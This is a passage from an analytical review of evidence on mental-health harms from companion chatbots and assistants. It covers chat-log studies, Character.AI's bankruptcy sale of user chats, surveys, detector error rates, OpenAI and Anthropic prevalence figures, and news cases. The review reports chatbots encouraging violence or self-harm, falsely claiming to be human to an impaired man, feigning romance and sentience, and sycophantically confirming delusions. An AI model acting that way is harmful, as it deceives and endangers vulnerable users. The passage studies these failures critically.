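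That comparison would be an improvement, especially if it measured whether the user was more likely to continue after a romantic reply than after other replies, with the same number of messages already exchanged. Even then, the user might have continued because they were lonelier on the romantic evenings. Researchers could address this by randomly varying whether a chatbot returned affection, though that would be hard to do ethically with people at risk.

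Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could either promote heavy use or result from it, and they call for research into which causes which. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

They also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is better evidence about the order of events, because the user's message came first. But the "usual" rate is based on the whole collection, including conversations about physics or career plans. During a romantic exchange, nearly every romantic message follows another, so the 7.4 figure doesn't show who started the romance.

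### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent. They could not catch disclosures the model had missed, such as those phrased as euphemisms. Most of the disclosures probably came from very few people, since only three participants had five or more suicidal messages and only two had five or more violent ones.

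The table shows what the chatbot did within the next three messages. The percentages from Moore and colleagues include a small statistical adjustment. The approximate counts in brackets come from reversing that adjustment. A chatbot could do more than one of these things.

| Chatbot's response | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% (47) | 59.6% (50) |
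| Discouraged the act, or referred the user to help | 56.4% (40) | 16.7% (14) |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% (7) | 33.3% (28) |

In one passage, the researchers write that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, rather than a third. This is probably a mistake, since 17% is also the rate they give for chatbots discouraging violence.

Acknowledging someone's pain is not in itself a failure, and the researchers note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients. It is more worrying that chatbots did nothing to discourage the user after more than four in ten suicidal messages, although a chatbot might reasonably ask questions for a few messages first.

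The figures for encouragement are less reliable than they look because the researchers checked each user disclosure but not every chatbot reply. When humans checked the model's labels, they accepted only three of the ten messages marked as encouraging self-harm and three of the ten marked as encouraging violence, so the true counts may well be lower. They also accepted only three of the ten marked as discouraging violence, so chatbots may have discouraged it less often than the table suggests.

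In one of the replies, a chatbot plainly mishandled a crisis. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them", to "do it with her beside you".

### The missing comparison with unharmed users

The logs of these 19 people show chatbots claiming to be sentient in about 21% of their messages, but they don't show how often chatbots make such claims to people who chat just as much and stay well. If that rate were also about 21%, the claims would do little to explain why these 19 people came to harm, whereas a rate of 2% would make the claims look like a serious warning sign.

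The lack of a comparison also weakens some of the advice. Moore and colleagues note that many participants had repeated crises, and suggest that giving people a crisis line number may not work for everyone. This is plausible, but someone who called the number during their first crisis and recovered would be much less likely to be in the sample.

They also recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express love or friendship for users or claim to be sentient. That may be a sensible precaution, since these chatbots can help with tasks like homework without doing either. But a study of 19 harmed users can't show how much harm the rule would prevent, or how many people would lose a relationship that was doing them good.

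Logs that ordinary users donate can supply part of the comparison. A company's own records would be better, because they include both people who came to harm and people who did not, without relying on volunteers. The researchers urge companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. To protect participants, they did not release their own 19 logs in full, so outsiders can reuse their codes and software but can't check most of the labels against the original messages.

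### Character.AI's archive goes to auction

Character.AI probably holds the largest archive of companion conversations. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and is now selling the business that holds the archive.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means the buyer doesn't take on the seller's debts and lawsuits.

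Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition became the opening bidder for the app and its user data a day after it was incorporated in Delaware. The judge approved it in that role on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Harrison Dupré reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The US Trustee, the arm of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, warned the court that Character.AI's privacy policy was "ambiguous" about selling chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The Trustee's filing also quotes a character that called itself a "confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission. A company's policy may allow it to share chats that its chatbot promised to keep private, and a user in distress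 is more likely to remember the chatbot's promise. On 18 November the Trustee appointed an ombudsman to advise the court on privacy.

Later that month, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The archive links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and includes risk scores for users the company had flagged.

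Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won its bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Adults' chat histories will move with the platform so that adults can keep using it, but those of under-18s will not. The company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. If the court approves the sale after the hearing on 7 and 8 December, the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

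The judge could approve the sale with conditions. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar sale in 2025, Delaware decided not to oppose it after the parties revised the privacy terms. Alaska withdrew its objection on condition that the buyer receive certain data only from residents who had signed a consent form, according to Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025). A rule like Alaska's would protect Character.AI's users, but it would also reduce a nearly complete archive to another set of chats from volunteers.

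### What the sale does to the evidence

Researchers could use this archive to compare people who came to harm with people who used the same product over the same months and did not, a comparison they can't make with the 19 logs. The risk scores could also show which users the company had identified as in danger. But Character.AI's announcement does not mention access for researchers, and a new owner has little reason to invite a study that might find its product harmful. Users who confided in a "therapist" character also never agreed to become research subjects, so any study would need strict controls on who could read the chats.

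The chats of under-18s matter most to cases like Garcia's, and the company does not explain in its announcement what will happen to them. Keeping them from the buyer protects children from having their secrets resold, but if the company then deletes the chats, it will destroy the best evidence of what its characters wrote to children who had given their ages. And if the company relies on the age in the account, the chats of a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 will still go to the buyer.

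A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, so Kentucky may be able to keep seeking records. Companies generally have to preserve evidence for lawsuits they face or expect. This should protect the chats of a child whose family has already sued, but it gives much less protection to parents who have not yet found the conversations. If the buyer takes the platform free of old claims, families may also have to subpoena the buyer as a third party, and the employees who understood the old safety systems may have left.

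Character.AI lets users export their data or delete their accounts, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, so families with access to an account can still save a copy. The export may leave out the company's risk scores and hidden instructions. A parent who deletes a child's account to keep the data from a buyer may erase the only record the family could have obtained.

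The models are also evidence, and if the company destroyed an old one, experts could no longer rerun a dead child's messages on it. But Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the attorneys general asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, citing earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training.

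According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of each model's training data sources and the consents that applied. Those records may show whether the company trained its models on Sewell Setzer's chats. Jones notes that this is still unknown, even though Setzer's mother has settled her case.

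## Ordinary users: surveys and large samples of conversations

Researchers cannot yet study an archive like Character.AI's, so they learn about ordinary users from surveys, chats donated by volunteers and figures that companies choose to publish. These sources show that many people confide in chatbots and that only a tiny share of conversations with general assistants show signs of delusion or crisis. On Character.AI, people who mainly want company report lower well-being than other users, but it is unclear whether the chatbot is the cause.

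### How many young people confide in chatbots

In autumn 2025, 12% of American 13- to 17-year-olds said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, 16% for casual conversation and 54% for schoolwork, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). One in ten American adults gets emotional support from chatbots, and one in five adults under 30 does, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

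Other surveys give higher numbers, partly because they ask different questions. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support", which could include asking a single question about a quarrel with a friend. In an online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). The difference between 12% and 33% is not evidence of growth, since Gallup asked a different question of people in many countries.

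About 93% of Gallup's respondents also had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both percentages describe the whole sample, only 7% lacked such a friendship, so at least 26% had both a close friend and an AI companion. That is nearly four in five of those with a companion, though some of them may still be lonely.

News reports can make emotional use sound more common than it is. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for those two purposes. The figure combines them, so it doesn't mean that 80% of teenagers turn to a chatbot for comfort. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the way children use chatbots is "tied to" their mental health, but that phrase doesn't specify which affects the other.

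The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but many users are younger. Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's media use, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

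These percentages don't measure emotional dependence, because a girl who once asked ChatGPT how to apologise to her sister counts the same as one who talks to a companion chatbot until 3 a.m. every night.

### Well-being among Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring this in their 2025 survey of Character.AI users, first circulated as *The Rise of AI Companions*. They recruited adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of the 1,131 people who finished the survey, 237 also donated chats, totaling 464,687 messages. The donors chose which conversations to share, so they may have held back the most embarrassing or distressing ones.

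The researchers measured well-being by averaging six answers about life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They identified companionship use in three ways, because many people who say they use the app for fun also call a character their friend. The table shows how each measure of companionship use related to well-being, adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, time since joining and intensity of use.

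| Measure of companionship use | Difference in well-being | Wider gap with more intense use? | Wider gap with more disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User named companionship as the main purpose | −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| User described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | −0.32 | No | No clear sign |
| Larger share of companionship sessions in donated chats | −0.27 | No clear sign | Could not be estimated |

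These differences seem to be in points on the well-being questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues call them standardised, which would normally mean they have no units, but their equations start from a baseline of about 4.6. On that reading, people who named companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower than otherwise similar users. Everyone in the survey used Character.AI, so the comparison is with people who used it for other purposes, such as entertainment, not with people who had no chatbot.

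Overall, more intense use went with higher well-being in the survey data. The intensity score combined time spent, number of characters, how attached people felt and how far chatting had become part of their day. The researchers also report that the companionship gap was wider among intense users, but the data don't show that heavy companionship users felt worse than light ones.

Among people with other main purposes, well-being scores were 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of extra intensity (roughly the difference between an average user and a fairly heavy one). For companionship users, the slope was 0.31 lower, or −0.01, so their well-being was about the same however intensely they used the app. The gap between the two groups widened with intensity because the other users' scores rose.

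The same calculation gives a more worrying result for disclosure (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Companionship users who were more willing to share personal thoughts reported lower well-being, perhaps because unhappy people have more to confide. In the donated chats, the most revealing conversations were mainly about emotional distress (60.8%), and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Many people in trouble are evidently confiding in Character.AI's characters, whether or not the chats make their troubles worse.

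Both patterns appeared clearly only among the about 133 participants who named companionship as their main purpose, not among the much larger group who merely described their chatbot as a friend or partner. I would expect a strong effect of intensity to appear in both groups, so these results need to be replicated before anyone bases policy on them.

The researchers also tested whether a companion chatbot makes up for a lack of friends. If it did, companionship use should look less harmful, or even helpful, among people with few close friends and relatives. They found no sign of this. People with larger networks reported higher well-being, but the well-being gap associated with companionship use was about the same for small and large networks. Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging, so the score would be less sensitive to the benefit of a chatbot that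 cheered someone up without improving their social life.

### Which came first

Zhang and colleagues asked about chatbot use and well-being in the same survey. Suppose a survey in June finds 40 lonely people among 100 companionship users and 20 among 100 other users. Each group may have had 20 lonely people in January, and the companion then made another 20 of its users lonely. Or the same 40 users may already have been lonely in January and downloaded the app for that reason, and it changed nothing. The June answers would be identical in both cases, and no statistical adjustment could tell the two apart, because the survey did not measure loneliness in January.

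Surveying the same people repeatedly, as Folk and Dunn did, is better than asking them once to recall how they felt months earlier, because someone who is lonely now may remember the past as lonelier than it was. Their results hint that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

Surveys taken months apart could also miss effects that happen within hours. A man might turn to his companion chatbot because he is having a bad evening, then feel lonelier after two hours of talking to it, and the surveys could miss both effects.

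Surveys of current users also leave out people who have quit. Nearly half of the participants in the 2025 survey had used Character.AI for more than a year. The survey would not have included someone who quit after a month because the characters upset her, or someone who quit because she had made friends and no longer needed the app.

### Dependence and harm in donated chats

Nguyen and colleagues looked for dependence in conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, rather than relying on what people notice about themselves, as surveys do. Drawing on earlier research, they listed 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They removed transcripts that were purely role-play, since a user who writes "I can't live without you" while playing a character may be quite content.

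Three to five people independently labelled each transcript, message by message, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. For example, if a man told the chatbot he was already sad about his divorce, his sadness would not count. The labellers agreed fairly well, with a median agreement score of 0.76 after correction for chance.

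Signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but the list of signs is broad. The one found in the most conversations, 58 of the 72 with any sign, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One user was counted for asking a character about its "life as a spy". The sign that occurred most often overall was sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues accept that neither is a problem in itself.

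The signs closest to dependence were much rarer. In 16 of the 114 conversations (14%), users sought emotional support from the chatbot in a way the researchers labelled as dependence. In five, users told the chatbot that it met their needs as nobody else could, and in five they said they had no need to talk to other people. Only one conversation showed a user compulsively returning to the app. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the messages that showed any sign.

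Compulsive use may be more common than this suggests. Among the 63 participants whose chats had usable dates, the median history covered about 2.4 hours, which is too short to show a habit of coming back. These chats are a good sample of what people say to companions, but not of relationships that last for months.

Twelve conversations, each from a different person, contained visible harm, and the cases varied widely. In one, a user disliked a chatbot's sense of humour and turned down its offer of friendship. In another, a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. He wrote that he felt unheard and heartbroken. A third user's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. That would be good advice for someone else, but it reminded her that she couldn't afford one, and she wrote that she was beginning to hate herself.

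Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often signs of overreliance appeared together with harm. Emotional dependence appeared with a harm 25 times, but in 11 of those the harm was itself "dependency", so part of the overlap comes from the definitions. They counted labels rather than users, so one talkative user can add many to the total.

It would be more useful to compare the 72 people whose conversations showed signs of overreliance with the 42 whose conversations didn't. Even if all 12 harmful conversations came from the 72, the other 60 people had no visible harm in the chats they donated, though the chats can't show harms such as a failed exam or a neglected friend.

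### Why a good detector can give a bad count

Larger studies depend on software because nobody can read millions of conversations. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three openly available language models could find each of the 14 behaviours, and judged that they could find 12 of them. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the real cases and most of its flags are correct. They tried many combinations of model and instructions and reported the best for each behaviour, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would in a fresh test.

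They also built test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. It is far rarer in real conversations, so a flag there is less likely to be correct. One such behaviour, emotional deference, means letting the chatbot judge important feelings, such as whether one is right to be hurt. The best detector for it scored 0.93. If it found 93% of real cases and 93% of its flags were correct, then in a test with 100 real cases and 400 others, it would wrongly flag about seven of the 400, or 1.7%.

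The full collection had 87 real cases of deference among 12,726 user messages. The detector would find 81 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 1.7% of the other 12,639 messages, or about 218. Nearly three in four flags would be wrong, so counting flags would make deference seem more than three times as common as it was. The true share of wrong flags might be lower, since the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test, and they warn that its results don't show how precise the detectors would be in real use.

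### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so these percentages can't be added together.

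OpenAI did not convert these percentages into numbers of people. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At 0.15%, that is 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. The technology newsletter Platformer reached the same figure. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so the number would be 1.8 million if the rate hasn't changed since October 2025.

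These totals may be well off in either direction. The share of users that a detector flags is made up of two parts:

share flagged = (share of real cases × fraction found) + (share of everyone else × fraction wrongly flagged)

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users its detector flagged, and that the detector finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Even that low error rate would produce most of the flags, and the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. If the detector instead missed half of the real cases but never flagged anyone wrongly, the true share would be 0.30%, or 2.4 million people.

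OpenAI explains this problem in a footnote, comparing its detector to a medical test for a rare disease, and calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. But it did not publish the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the count is too high or too low. The detector also relies only on what people write, so the 1.2 million leaves out people who are planning suicide but show no sign of it in their messages.

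The figures don't show how many of these people received a bad reply. OpenAI says an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by about 65% in conversations about suicide and about 80% in those about emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the earlier rate. If one reply in ten fell short before the update, a 65% cut would leave about one in 29, which would still affect a great many people, but the problem would be much smaller if the earlier rate was one in a thousand. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

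Nor do the figures show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since OpenAI gives no base rate for similar people who don't use it.

### What people bring to Claude

Anthropic publishes figures for its assistant, Claude, based on the number of conversations instead of the number of people. Rates per conversation will often be lower than rates per user. For example, if someone has 49 conversations a week about spreadsheets and one about wanting to die, only 2% of his conversations are about wanting to die, but a count of users would include him as one person in danger.

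Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal, and under 0.5% as companionship or role-play. Anthropic had already excluded conversations about writing stories. Claude is trained to discourage romantic role-play and is open only to adults, so these figures are weak evidence of how people use Character.AI. Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

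A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that about 6% of conversations sought advice on personal decisions. This new category included careers and money, so the figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One common failure was agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

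Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user argued with it (18% against 9%). This is bad for someone in a delusional spiral, who is likely to argue with any doubt the chatbot expresses. Anthropic says it used the findings to train newer models and that one of them was sycophantic half as often when giving relationship advice. Another Claude model did the grading, and staff checked only a small part of it by hand.

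*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, comes closest to counting delusional spirals. The researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100, the potential distortion of beliefs was severe, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

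In some of these, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. Most of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs escalated, usually because the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 19 logs, so it is not limited to people in support groups or to GPT-4o.

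| Source | What was counted | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Conversations for companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
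| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |

Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk to beliefs at this rate. That assumes people use it as they use Claude, where about 40% of conversations concern software. A moderate or severe risk to beliefs, values or actions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. An app that people use mainly for company could therefore have a much higher rate.

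The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on a distorted belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a minimum, because few people come back to tell a chatbot what happened next. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of the users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, so they would presumably have answered no if a survey had asked whether Claude had harmed them. Some might have said it had helped them see the truth.

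Detector error affects these figures too. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as agreement. This level of accuracy is enough to show that relationship conversations carry more risk than programming ones, but it gives much less assurance about a category as rare as one conversation in 1,300.

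### The benefits people report

Many Character.AI users in the 2025 survey said their chatbots gave them emotional support, eased their loneliness or improved their mood. Others described excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from people. The same person can experience both. One of the 12 users whose chats showed harm told her companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. She also felt guilty for not spending more time with it and feared it no longer cared whether she came back.

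In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that people's language usually became slightly more positive during supportive conversations with Claude. This is mildly reassuring, since a chatbot that regularly drove people into despair should make their language more negative. But people tend to open with the problem and then discuss it more calmly, so, as the company acknowledges, their tone might improve even if the conversation did them no good.

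Users' approval is an even weaker guide. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. For example, a man who suspects his brother of plotting against him may find an answer very helpful because it confirms his suspicion.

The most striking claim of benefit comes from a survey of students who used Replika, some of whom said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. There is no reason to think they were lying, and if even a small share of the app's millions of users had the same experience, that would be many people. But everyone in the survey used Replika, so it can't show how many would have recovered without it. Suicidal thoughts often come and go, and students whose thoughts lifted while they were using Replika might credit the app when a friend or the passage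 of time had helped them. The survey also could not include anyone who had died or had left the app because it made things worse.

A bereaved parent who believes a chatbot caused a death faces the same difficulty. To test the students' claim, researchers would need to follow people with suicidal thoughts from before they started using a companion and compare them with similar people who never used one. They would also need to count those who got worse as carefully as those who recovered.

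## News investigations, personal accounts and clinical case reports

Surveys and large collections of chats rarely show what later happened to users. Reporters and clinicians start with a person who came to harm and work backwards, so they can check details that surveys don't cover, such as a death certificate or a week without sleep. But they seldom meet people who used the same chatbot and stayed well.

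### A journey to meet "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after he set out at night to meet a woman who was actually "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. His family gave the chat transcript to the news agency Reuters, where Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

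The whole exchange is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. Its messages professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code. The top of the chat had a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type.

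According to the headline, the chatbot invited Wongbandue to New York. But in the transcript, the chatbot first offered to visit him in New Jersey, and he suggested going to it instead.

He fell near a university car park while hurrying to catch a train, and died three days later. The death certificate lists neck injuries as the cause, and an Apple AirTag in his jacket tracked his route. The account of the rest of that day relies mostly on his relatives' memories. They say his wife hid his phone and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. The police department did not respond to Reuters' questions. His relatives also describe his growing confusion and a dementia screening that his wife had booked, which medical records could confirm.

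The causal claim is stronger here than in most of the suicide cases. Wongbandue left home because he believed a woman was waiting for him, and the transcript shows that he got this belief from the chatbot. His daughter thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him. She may be right, although a confused man might have set out anyway, and he could have fallen on any other errand. The chatbot's main failure was falsely claiming to be human. Nothing in the short exchange suggests emotional dependence.

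### Meta's internal rules

Horwitz had also seen the internal rules that Meta's staff and contractors used when building and training its chatbots. Under these rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

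Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were errors that contradicted company policies, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Their approval is hard to reconcile with Stone's explanation, though reviewers can miss passages in a 200-page document.

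The rules show what Meta was willing to accept, but not what its chatbots wrote to children or how often. They bear more directly on Wongbandue's case because they did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet in person, so Billie's lie apparently broke none of them.

Horwitz's account of the pressure behind the rules has weaker support. Two unnamed people told him that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions, and Meta did not comment.

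In 2026, Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on Meta. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), lists a death among the "direct harms" the investigation revealed. That is a stronger causal claim than Horwitz made.

In 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with "Eliza", a character on the app Chai. People often cite the case as the first death linked to a companion chatbot, but the public evidence is limited. The report drew on some of his messages and the account of his widow, whom the paper did not name. She blamed the chatbot but said he was already deeply anxious about climate change. Without the full chat log or his medical records, outsiders can't tell how ill he was before he started using the app.

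### Three hundred hours with "Lawrence"

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next also ran the newspaper's analysis, under the title *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

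The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. Until then he had mostly asked it about things like recipes, though he had also vented to it during his divorce. Five days in, he named the chatbot Lawrence. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was.

The transcript is more than 3,000 pages long. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI tools to search and summarise the chats, and wrote code to check their statistics. They may have missed some passages, but they weren't relying on excerpts a lawyer had chosen. They also asked the mathematician Terence Tao about the theory, and he was not persuaded by the formulas or by the programs ChatGPT had written to prove them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has since studied the conversation separately, according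 to Fortune (2025).

Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he used cannabis regularly and used more as the conversation became more stressful. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought the cannabis was significant because it can cause psychosis. Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan based her assessment on text written during the episode, while the therapist first saw Brooks in July, after it had ended.

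Brooks's best friend, Louis, and other friends also believed in the discovery, though they mostly heard about it from Brooks and hadn't spent weeks absorbed in the chat. This suggests that the material was fairly persuasive in itself, whatever Brooks's state of mind.

Brooks's delusion ended when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. But when the reporters gave excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation to a version of Gemini, it continued much as ChatGPT had. The responses probably differed because Brooks presented the theory as a single far-fetched claim, while the excerpts presented it as an established story.

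### What OpenAI's employees described

Interviews with employees can help explain why a company released a particular version of its chatbot, which chat logs can't show. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o on users in the spring of 2025. Four employees said that users preferred one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered users too much, but OpenAI released it on 25 April and withdrew it within days.

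OpenAI's safety research lead had told the Times that the company optimises for retention, meaning that people return regularly, rather than for hours of use. The employees' account is consistent with that, and suggests that a company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot without trying to prolong conversations.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the reporters say these included the March one. Adam Raine died on 11 April, so he had probably been using the March version for his last two weeks.

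Some OpenAI employees had worried about companionship years earlier. In 2020 Replika was using the company's language model, and users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger spoke on the record, so lawyers could question her under oath more easily than an anonymous source.

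The Times also found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody knows how many similar cases the Times missed, so we can't estimate from its count how common such crises are.

### 185 reports of harm

The Human Line Project collected reports of harm through a form on its website. Moore and colleagues had found some of their 19 participants through the same support organisation. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports it received between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 from people about their own experience and 90 about someone else's, mostly from close relatives and partners.

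Two raters with clinical experience read each report and noted what it described, and a third settled their disagreements. Nobody checked the reports against medical records or chat logs. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68.1% of reports and Character.AI in 8.1%. Companionship was the most common reason for use, though raters identified it in only 20.0% of reports.

The table shows how many reports clearly described each feature.

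| Feature described | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 46 (48.4%) | 56 (62.2%) |
| Loss of sleep | 18 (18.9%) | 11 (12.2%) |
| Compulsive use | 20 (21.1%) | 4 (4.4%) |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 20 (21.1%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 36 (37.9%) | 23 (25.6%) |
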